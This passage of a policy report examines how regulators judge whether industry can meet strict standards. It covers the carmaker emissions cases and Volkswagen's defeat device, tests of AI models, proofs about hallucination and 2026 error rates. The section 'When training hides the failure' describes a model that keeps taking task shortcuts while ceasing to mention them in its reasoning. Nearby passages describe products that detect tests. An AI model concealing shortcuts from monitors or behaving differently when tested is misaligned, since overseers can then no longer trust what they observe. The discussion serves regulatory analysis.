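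Uncertain enforcement can still be quite effective. Suppose a last-minute improvement costs twice as much as the same improvement made early. In the final period of Kleit's model, a company that sees a 50% chance of relief still does 75% of the ideal amount of early work.

### The 1969 suit against the carmakers

The Justice Department's suit of January 1969 described an industry much like the one in Yao's model. It alleged that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors had conspired through their trade association since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. In 1955 they had agreed to license their patents on these controls to one another. In Puller's model, this kind of sharing removes the reason to innovate. But the government had encouraged carmakers to develop the controls together, as Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported when the suit began.

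The U.S. Senate record reprints a Justice Department memorandum with the prosecutors' evidence. One example was a valve that returns crankcase fumes to the engine, which carmakers fitted to their 1961 models in California. Internal letters from GM and Ford indicated that they could fit it nationwide in 1962, but the carmakers waited until the 1963 models, when politicians were threatening to require it.

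Exhaust controls followed a similar course. In March 1964 the association announced that its members aimed to meet California's exhaust limits with their 1967 models. Ford's management had told its engineers to be ready a year earlier, but an internal paper recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture".

Independent manufacturers upset this timetable. Under California law, controls would become compulsory on new cars once the state approved two devices, and the independents were close to getting theirs approved. Chrysler had also supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars fitted with its own system, which the other carmakers resented as a breach of their agreement. Later in 1964, GM and Ford announced that they could equip their 1966 models after all.

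No court decided whether this was an illegal conspiracy. The companies settled in 1969 by agreeing to stop cooperating, without admitting to breaking the law. Twenty-two states and several cities then sued to make them fit controls to older cars. The plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to the trial court's 1973 opinion, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) because antitrust law protects competition and could not be used to order a clean-up of the air. The memorandum is strong evidence that the companies coordinated their dates, but it gives only the prosecutors' side, and the delays it documents are mostly a year or two.

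The settlement barred carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The states' lawyers later acknowledged that the companies were now "competing like crazy". But the ban created what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an "information vacuum", so EPA had to use its own hearings and technical studies to find out what the industry could do.

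### Forecasts of ruin and actual costs

In 1972 GM vice-president Ernest Starkman told Congress that requiring catalysts on 1975 models could conceivably stop the company's entire production. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, warned that the requirement would shut down Ford and put 800,000 people out of work unless EPA suspended it. The stoppage Starkman warned of did not happen, even though most 1975 cars had catalysts. Nobody can test Iacocca's forecast, because EPA suspended the limits.

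Hwang and Peak (2006), in *Innovation and Regulation in the Automobile Sector*, collected these warnings and compared later forecasts with actual costs per car.

| Standard | Carmakers' forecast | Regulator's forecast | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California low-emission cars (1994 dollars) | $1,689 | $199 | $168 |
| California ultra-low-emission cars, midsize (1994 dollars) | $2,799 | $312 | $336 |
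| US limits for 1996 (2001 dollars) | $432 | $150 | $88 |

Hwang worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported stricter limits, and the figures for actual costs come largely from regulators' own staff. Even so, the gap between estimated and actual costs is too large to dismiss. A consulting firm hired by the industry thought the carmakers' California figures were too high, but its own estimates were still four to six times the actual cost.

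Some of the overestimates were probably honest. Carmakers expected to need complicated new equipment for ultra-low-emission cars, but Honda met the standard in 1998 mostly by refining technology it already had. A regulator cannot simply divide every industry forecast by five, because companies would learn to inflate their forecasts further, and the regulator could not tell honest warnings from exaggerated ones.

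### What competitors and suppliers revealed

Honda sold few cars in the United States when it gave regulators some of their best evidence on feasibility. Its founder had told his engineers to clean the exhaust inside the engine instead of relying on a catalyst. Their CVCC engine had a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture in the chamber, and the flame spread into the cylinder, where the mixture was too lean for a spark plug to light reliably. The extra air helped burn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and the lower peak temperature reduced nitrogen oxides.

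EPA tested Honda's engine in late 1972 and found that it met the 1975 limits without a catalyst. Honda then answered doubts about larger cars by converting a Chevrolet Impala, which also met the limits. Detroit carmakers had scoffed at the engine but licensed it in 1973, according to Hwang and Peak. The engine showed that meeting the limits was technically possible, but not that the industry could change ten million engines by 1975. Honda later switched to catalysts as the limits on nitrogen oxides tightened.

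Steve Albu, a former Chrysler engineer who joined California's air board, recalls in Hagerty's *Fifty years ago, the government decided to clean up car exhaust* that catalyst makers showed regulators their most advanced work because they wanted to sell it. In 1986 he and his colleagues fitted a Buick LeSabre with prototype parts from suppliers and lent it to carmakers' representatives to show that it drove well. The board accepted the results over the industry's objections, and Albu says his team used the same approach to tighten standards for a decade.

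But companies that say a strict standard is feasible have interests too. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models when companies seek stricter rules for their own products by supplying regulators with favourable science. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California research showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. That November the state adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's pending patents, which the company had not mentioned. Unocal had helped to shape a rule that let it charge its competitors, and Puller reports that courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed a patent. The cleaner petrol still cost drivers less than the state had forecast. Hwang and Peak report that officials expected it to add 12 to 17 cents a gallon, and that a 1997 price study put the increase at 5.4 cents.

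### When the regulator was too optimistic

Regulators who have learned to distrust industry can also dismiss a warning that turns out to be right, as California's air board did with its 1990 mandate for battery cars. Wallace, in *Driving Technology*, blames a relationship with industry so poor that officials could not distinguish forcing companies to develop a technology from forcing them to bring it to market.

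Congress made a larger mistake with cellulosic fuel, which is made from straw, wood and other fibrous plant material. In 2007 it required refiners to use 500 million gallons in 2012. EPA cut the quota to 8.65 million gallons, but producers made only about 20,000, so refiners had to buy credits from the government in place of fuel that did not exist. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the quota because EPA had deliberately favored an optimistic forecast to encourage the new industry.

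The penalties also fell on the wrong companies. Refiners had to pay when the fuel was unavailable, but they did not control the factories that were supposed to make it. A forcing standard works best on companies that can do the research themselves or pay a supplier to do it.

### Passing the test and polluting on the road

A regulator can learn from a test what a company has achieved only if the product behaves the same way after the test. In 1998 the main makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to a $1 billion settlement with EPA. The agency had accused them of programming engines to meet the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but to pollute more during steady motorway driving in order to save fuel. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, object that such settlements impose new rules without the public consultation that normal rulemaking requires. Caterpillar,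 one of the engine makers, partly funded their work.

After the settlement, engineers at West Virginia University developed portable instruments that could measure a lorry's exhaust on the road. In 2013 Gregory Thompson and colleagues there used similar equipment to test three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both met the US nitrogen oxide limit of 0.07 grams per mile in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads.

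Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is driven on rollers. During the test it ran the pollution controls fully, and at other times it turned them down. For more than a year, the company blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

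When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that the fraud began after supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the new American emissions limits and still attracted enough customers. They did not tell regulators this. For several years, Volkswagen's sales were false evidence that carmakers could meet the standard cheaply, and honest competitors had to explain why they could not do the same.

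Much of the excess pollution from diesel cars in Europe did not involve this software. In 2014 Vicente Franco and colleagues reported that modern diesel cars driven on the road emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. Since September 2017, new models sold in the European Union have also had to pass a test in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board. Regulators at first allowed emissions in this test to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and from 2020 about 1.4 times. Independent measurements have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new test.

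Road tests are harder to game because traffic, hills and weather vary, so a carmaker cannot tune an engine to one fixed sequence of speeds. EPA also made its testing less predictable in September 2015, when it told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions outside the standard procedure.

### Can a test predict what an AI model will do?

Anyone can question a chatbot that is on sale, whereas outsiders could not drive Ford's prototypes in 1972. But a developer knows much more than its customers about its unreleased models, its training methods and the cost of reducing errors further. Regulators who want to rely on tests also have to decide how much a good result proves.

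Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that test results prove very little about a language model's safety, because a safety test is useful only if a causal theory connects its results with later performance. Newton's laws, for example, imply that a car that protects people in a crash at 50 km/h will also do so at lower speeds. Doctors have similar theories about how a patient's weight affects the right dose of a drug. There is no such theory for today's language models. They are built with deep learning, which adjusts billions of numbers to fit patterns in data, and nobody knows which patterns a model will rely on.

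Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on six requests, and the dangerous ones all happen to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing every request with that word, but still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked without using it. They conclude that regulators should require human oversight wherever a failure would be too serious to accept, however well a model scores. For less risky uses, they propose warning labels like those on cigarettes.

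Their history of car safety is too simple. Engineers knew Newton's laws, but airbags that had passed a crash test with a man-sized dummy still killed children. Volkswagen's engineers understood how their engine worked, which made it easier to cheat on emissions tests. A causal theory doesn't ensure that a test covers the people at risk, or that the product can't detect when it is being tested.

A causal theory is also not always necessary. Doctors used many effective drugs before anyone knew how they worked, because trials showed that patients improved. A regulator could likewise draw 3,000 requests at random from a chatbot's actual use. If the chatbot handled all of them safely, the regulator could be 95% confident that it failed on fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests.

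Such a sample provides little evidence about users who deliberately try to make the model misbehave, or about a new group of users with different questions. It is also too small to rule out a disaster that happens once in a million uses. Stanovsky and colleagues add that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may teach it quirks of that test, much as models learn to guess when tests reward guessing. Regulators can reduce this problem by using fresh questions, though the researchers point out that it has appeared even with hidden questions.

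Their argument is therefore strongest against a single fixed test that permits every later use. It is a weaker reason to ignore test results altogether, which would mean treating a model that fails once in ten uses like one that fails once in a million. Human oversight also needs testing, because the researchers worry that a human supervisor may become a "rubber stamp".

### When training hides the failure

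Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Training could make this evidence less reliable. To discourage shortcuts, such as satisfying the letter of a task without doing the work, a developer might penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model may then keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks before this training and mentioned 80 of them, and afterwards took 90 and mentioned 20. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 75% fall, although the total fell by 10%. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 20 to 70.

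As with Volkswagen's cars, the tests would make the problem look much smaller than it is, but this could happen without anyone intending to deceive. An outsider who saw only the 75% fall could not tell that anything was wrong.

### Letting outsiders in

One remedy would be to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, much as regulators station examiners inside large banks. The evaluators could then see unreleased models and training records as well as the finished product.

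Evaluators with this kind of access might find problems that no test of a finished chatbot would reveal, such as a badly designed penalty in training. They would also depend less on the developer's account of what it had tried. But bank examiners work for a government that can demand documents and order a bank to change what it does, while evaluators invited by a developer have to accept its terms. Those terms might let the developer withhold the records that would show whether a fix is possible, or delay the evaluators' report until after a regulator has had to decide.

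## Mathematical arguments that language models must make errors

To judge whether engineers can fix a problem, regulators usually depend on evidence that companies hold, but anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof. Since 2023, several researchers have published proofs that language models must make errors. Each proof uses its own definition of an error, and most are compatible with a model that is almost always right. Journalists have nonetheless cited such proofs as a reason to accept hallucinations as permanent.

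### An answer key that defeats every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computer program that takes in one text and returns another. They assume a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and they call the rule that gives these answers the ground truth. The model can train on as many correctly answered questions as it needs. They define a model as hallucinating if it still gets at least one question wrong however long it trains.

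The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. A model is a program, and a program is a finite text, so a mathematician can put models in a numbered list, with a separate entry for each stage of a model's training. A second list contains the possible questions, and the two lists form the rows and columns of a table. The mathematician then defines a ground truth that contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the table's diagonal.

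| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list therefore gives at least one wrong answer. A better design or more training data would not help, because the argument depends only on the models' answers. Having a model check its own work would not help either, because the model and its checking procedure together are another program on the list.

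The proof does not show how often a model errs. Each model in the table gets one question in three wrong, but with a million models and a million questions, each might get only one in a million wrong. Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can make infinitely many errors. In this version, the true answer to question 5 differs from the answers of models 1 to 5, so model 5 fails on question 5 and on every later question. Model 1,000,000 could still be right about the first 999,999 questions, and those might be the only ones anyone asks.

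In the proof, the mathematician also chooses the ground truth after seeing the models' answers, like an examiner who writes the answer key after reading the exam papers. The proof therefore shows only that each model errs in some possible world, not that every model errs in ours. A pocket calculator, for example, correctly answers sums that nobody has typed in before, and would be wrong only in a world with different arithmetic.

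Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. This step requires real questions on which a model must fail, and they list some. One is to list every string of *n* letters using only A and B. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so any model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail once *n* is large enough. At *n* = 100, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries, too many for anyone to read. Another is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case.

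A sensible reply to such a question would be "I don't know". The formal definition counts that reply as an error unless it is the official answer, but Xu and colleagues also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that their theorem does not apply to models that consult databases, search engines or calculators, because these models get information about the ground truth from outside their training examples. Many chatbots now use such tools.

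Xu and colleagues conclude that models without such aids or human control should not make safety-critical decisions automatically, and that regulators should prevent uses beyond a model's abilities. This may be good policy, but the theorem is a poor argument for it, because it applies equally to a model that gets one answer in a trillion wrong and to one that gets half of them wrong. The theorem does give regulators a reason not to require a general-purpose model to answer every conceivable question correctly.

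### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors people see in practice. They measure the probability that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly chosen user question.

An infinite set of questions can have a very small probability of being asked. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but only about one user in a million (1/2²⁰) asks one of them.

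Suzuki and colleagues prove that developers can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as they like, whatever the correct answers are and whatever mix of questions users ask. The developers need enough training examples, all correct and drawn from that same mix. The proof uses a deliberately crude training method that stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank when a question is unfamiliar. With enough examples, it will have stored almost every question users are likely to ask.

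However, the number of examples needed is enormous. Suppose that users write with 26 letters and a space, and that about 99.5% of their questions have ten characters or fewer. Under the proof's formula, developers would need more than 40 billion billion examples to be 99% sure that the hallucination rate is below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method could do much better than memorising unless it made assumptions about the structure of language.

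Real language has much structure, so real models learn from far less data, but the theorem does not establish how low their error rates can go. The theorem is mainly useful to a regulator for answering the objection that a maximum error rate is mathematically impossible to meet. It does not establish whether industry could meet a particular limit by a deadline at an acceptable cost.

### Facts that appear only once

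Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a minimum error rate for one kind of model and one kind of fact. The facts are arbitrary ones, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. They define a hallucination as a false statement of this kind. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, so the errors they predict do not come from bad data. They treat a statement as a fact if it can appear in the documents from which the training text is drawn, so a myth repeated in those documents would count as a fact.

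The model must also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with about that probability, on average.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, four give Marie Curie's, and two give those of two private individuals, once each. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves unseen by taking the share of observations that occur exactly once. Here that share is two in ten, so about 20% of future birthday statements should concern people missing from the training text.

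A calibrated model has to allow for these people, so about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be new ones. But it has no information about these dates. If it picks one of 365 days at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

Ten statements are too few for the theorem itself, which contains several corrections. With at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of training documents)

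The last correction is only 0.02 percentage points for a billion documents. The correction before it is tiny for lunches, because people could have eaten a vast number of meals that they did not. For birthdays, however, it is 300 ÷ 364, or 82 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version in which this correction is only 2 ÷ 364. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples, 20% of them facts that appear once, this version gives a minimum of about 19%.

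Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it rewards accurate prediction. If a model gave some group of statements too much probability overall, lowering that probability would improve its score, so training pushes the model to do so. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after post-training. Kalai and Vempala expect post-training to reduce hallucinations but make models less calibrated, and they warn that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

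The result also does not apply to facts that appear many times or facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala note that a published article's title usually appears in several places, including indexes and the web pages of the people who wrote it. They therefore see no statistical reason why a model must invent references, even though models were notorious for doing so. The same reasoning should apply to published court rulings. If so, the theorem does not imply that the invented cases for which the New York law firm was fined were unavoidable.

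A model needs space to store even the facts that appear often in its training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) connects hallucination with membership testing, the problem of deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s how much memory this takes when the set is a small part of all the possible items. A program that recognises every stored fact but wrongly accepts a share ε of falsehoods needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is 6.6 bits if it accepts 1% of falsehoods and 10 bits if it accepts 0.1%. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so a program that accepts 1% of falsehoods would still accept three or four per person. Errors of this kind are unavoidable only in the sense that the memory needed to prevent them is too expensive, and preventing them costs less as memory gets cheaper.

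### Why producing a true statement is harder than recognising one

Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument, not limited to errors about birthdays, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They published a revised version in Nature as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, then compare the task of producing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random errors.

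Any language model can serve as a judge in this test. It accepts a statement if the probability that it would produce that statement is greater than 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − miscalibration

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the judge accepts a statement only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/*E*. A falsehood that the judge accepts is therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

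Now suppose the judge rejects true statements. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements about the same total probability as they have in real text. But each true statement among them gets very little, and the falsehoods far outnumber the true statements. Most of that total therefore goes to falsehoods, so the model will sometimes produce them.

This minimum can be close to the actual error rate. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person missing from the training text gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, and the judge rejects any date with a probability below 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the judge misjudges 50% of the statements. The minimum error rate is therefore 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

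The theorem lets researchers apply what they already know about classification mistakes to language models. Some of these mistakes come from a poor model rather than missing facts. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model could not correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If it chose "her mind" for one, it would choose the same for the other, so it would be wrong at least half the time on this pair. Later models can take the whole sentence into account.

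In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered two or three. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. This change in method fixed a failure that a regulator who saw only the first model's answers might have thought permanent.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

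Post-training could teach models to abstain when they lack a fact, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth could give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is:

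*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.) For a threshold of 90%, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. The table shows the expected score from answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.75 (error costs 3) | *t* = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
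|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only in the last row.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam once had them. The new proposal is to state the penalty in each question of the main tests that developers compete on, because they can ignore a separate test for hallucinations. A single model can then do well under every penalty by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. But users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that follows stated penalties well might still misjudge what a patient or a lawyer needs.

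Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. OpenAI chooses how to train its own models, so it is convenient for the company if the errors are attributed to tests that the whole field uses. The argument about scoring is still sound. A regulator that required a minimum share of right answers but set no penalty for wrong ones would encourage the guessing it wanted to stop.

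### What abstaining costs

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no post-training. They describe a system that would never hallucinate. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This disproves the claim that every possible system must make errors. But such a system could hardly replace a chatbot, because people use chatbots largely to answer questions that nobody has put in a database.

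A model that answers a wider range of questions can rarely be certain. Even if its confidence is accurate and it abstains whenever that confidence is below 90%, about 8% of the answers it gives with 92% confidence will be wrong. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered.

An experiment in the Nature paper shows how large the cost can be. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models from 2025. They then added a simple check: each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the published scores imply these results:

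| GPT-5 | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| With the check | 42% | 14% | 44% |

For every 100 questions, the check would lose users 7 right answers and spare them 30 wrong ones. It lowered the share of right answers for all four models, so a developer who cared only about that figure would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check raised all four models' scores.

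The experiment also revealed a weakness in the case for abstention. When the researchers announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. Telling these models about the penalty was not enough, because they were too confident in their wrong answers.

Even in theory, a model that avoids errors by abstaining must leave some questions unanswered that have correct answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) brings abstention into the study of what programs can compute, and a variation on the diagonal argument shows the connection. Suppose a model always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is never wrong. A program asks the model, "Will this program print the word yes?" If the model replies "yes", the program prints "no". If the model replies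 "no" or "I don't know", the program prints "yes". The model must therefore reply "I don't know", although the correct answer is then "yes".

The model would be wrong if it replied "yes" or "no", so it has to abstain. The program then prints "yes", so the question had a definite answer that a model without errors could not give. There are infinitely many possible programs like this, so the model would have to abstain on infinitely many questions. Like the original diagonal argument, this one doesn't show how often ordinary users would go without an answer.

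### More confidence than the evidence supports

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the problem in the way a model combines what it has learned. He pictures this as an auction in which the model's components, each with some relevant knowledge, bid to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

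- the components report their knowledge truthfully;
- the answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied;
- every relevant component takes part;
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

He proves that when the components compete over a fact they share, no method of combining them can have all four properties.

A transformer can give an answer a higher probability than any of its components does. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that one component gives the first answer a probability of 80% while another gives it 60%. In odds, these are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The transformer adds its components' scores, which multiplies the odds, so the result is 6 to 1, or 86%. This is correct if the components learned from independent sources, because each adds evidence, but too high if both learned from the same news article.

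Whether confidence is excessive therefore depends on how one divides the model into components and what one assumes about them. Karpowicz accepts that the size of the excess depends on this division. He also says that excess confidence does not make an answer false, and that the conflict can disappear when the components do not compete. His theorem is therefore much narrower than its title suggests.

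Karpowicz's own example also casts doubt on his argument. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%, or it could reply that the countries were discussing trade but that it has no information on the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second reply as a compromise because users may find it unsatisfying, but most regulators would consider it the right answer.

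In the more practical part of his paper, he argues that no signal inside a model can guarantee that a statement is true, but that under certain conditions a program can check whether an answer goes beyond a set of approved documents. A bank could require this check for a chatbot that answers questions about its accounts. The check would miss errors in the documents and reject true answers that the documents did not support.

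### New situations and a wider range of answers

Most of these proofs assume that the world stays the same after training. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) drops this assumption. If future questions resemble the training examples, developers can reduce errors. But in an open world, where new situations keep arising, any method of generalising from the past will sometimes fail. A model that finished training before an election, for example, may name the wrong prime minister afterwards.

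A model can avoid many such errors by searching for recent news or declining to answer questions about recent events. The argument is strongest when the question gives no hint that anything has changed. It gives regulators a reason to keep testing a model after approving it, but it does not show that errors must be common at any particular time.

Other results concern the range of things a model can produce. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a game in which an opponent secretly picks a "language" from a known collection. A language here is a set of strings of symbols, which are called valid. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and the model wins if, from some point on, it produces only new valid strings. They proved that a model can win for any countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. This surprised researchers because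 Dana Angluin had shown in the 1980s that identifying the secret language is often impossible.

The model can avoid errors by limiting what it produces. Suppose the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown limit upwards. After seeing −10, 4 and 7, the model can produce 8, 9, 10 and so on for ever without an error. But these examples don't show whether −11 is valid. If the model produces −11, it may be wrong, and if it never goes below the lowest number it has seen, it may leave out infinitely many valid ones. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

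Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that, for most collections of languages, a large class of models cannot produce the full range of valid strings without errors. They also found that a model can eventually do so if someone shows it invalid strings labeled as such. In the example, the model could treat every whole number as valid until it saw one labeled "invalid". Developers give models corrections of this kind during post-training.

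Even without such labels, the trade-off is a smaller problem for a regulator than it sounds. A tax chatbot does not need to produce every true statement about tax, as long as it can answer the questions people ask. Losing some true statements matters more in open-ended work such as suggesting research ideas, where a model that repeats only safe statements is of little use.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the model in this game to keep making errors forever and limits only how often it makes them. For some collections of languages, the error rate can fall to zero even though the errors never stop. Others require a higher rate, and for at least one collection no model can guarantee any rate below 100%. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem implies that every collection that forces endless errors is uncountable, meaning too large for any numbered list. Any collection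 of languages that computer programs can define is countable, so the 100% result gives little reason to expect a high error rate in practice.

### What each result rules out

The table compares what the results imply for three possible requirements: no errors on any question, no errors from a model that may decline to answer, and a low error rate in a bounded task, such as answering questions about one country's tax rules.

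| Result | Rules out zero errors on every question? | Rules out zero errors if the model may abstain? | Rules out a low error rate in a bounded task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, for a ground truth chosen to contradict the model | No | No |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Yes, in the worst case | No | No; they prove that enough good data makes it possible |
| Kalai and Vempala | Yes, for calibrated models producing arbitrary facts | No | Only for calibrated models, if many of the facts appear once in training |
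| Kalai and colleagues | Yes, for calibrated models and facts they cannot learn | No | Only for calibrated models, if the task depends on such facts |
| Karpowicz | No; the theorem concerns confidence, not truth | No | No |
| *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* | Yes, if new situations keep arising | No | No, if the task changes little |
| *On the Limits of Language Generation* | Only if the model must also cover the full range of valid statements | No | No |
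| *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* | Yes, for some uncountable collections of languages | No | No |

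## How far language model errors have fallen by late 2026

None of the proofs predicts how often a chatbot will be wrong about an ordinary question, so regulators need measurements. Error rates for leading models in late 2026 range from about 2% to more than 20%. The rate depends on the task, on whether the model can look things up, and on how readily its developer lets it guess.

### How often models guess

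The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. Models have to answer from memory. The company then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, using a formula given in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

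The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

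The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model does not get right, not among all its answers. If a model with a rate of 59% gets 60 questions in 100 right, it guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40, which is about 24 wrong answers. At the same accuracy, a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two. A model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess, so at 70% accuracy a rate of 59% would mean about 18 wrong answers.

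The table shows each model's results per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its overall score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The 60% accuracy for GPT-6.2 Astra is an assumption and is probably too low, because only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
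| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 60 (assumed) | 24 | 16 |

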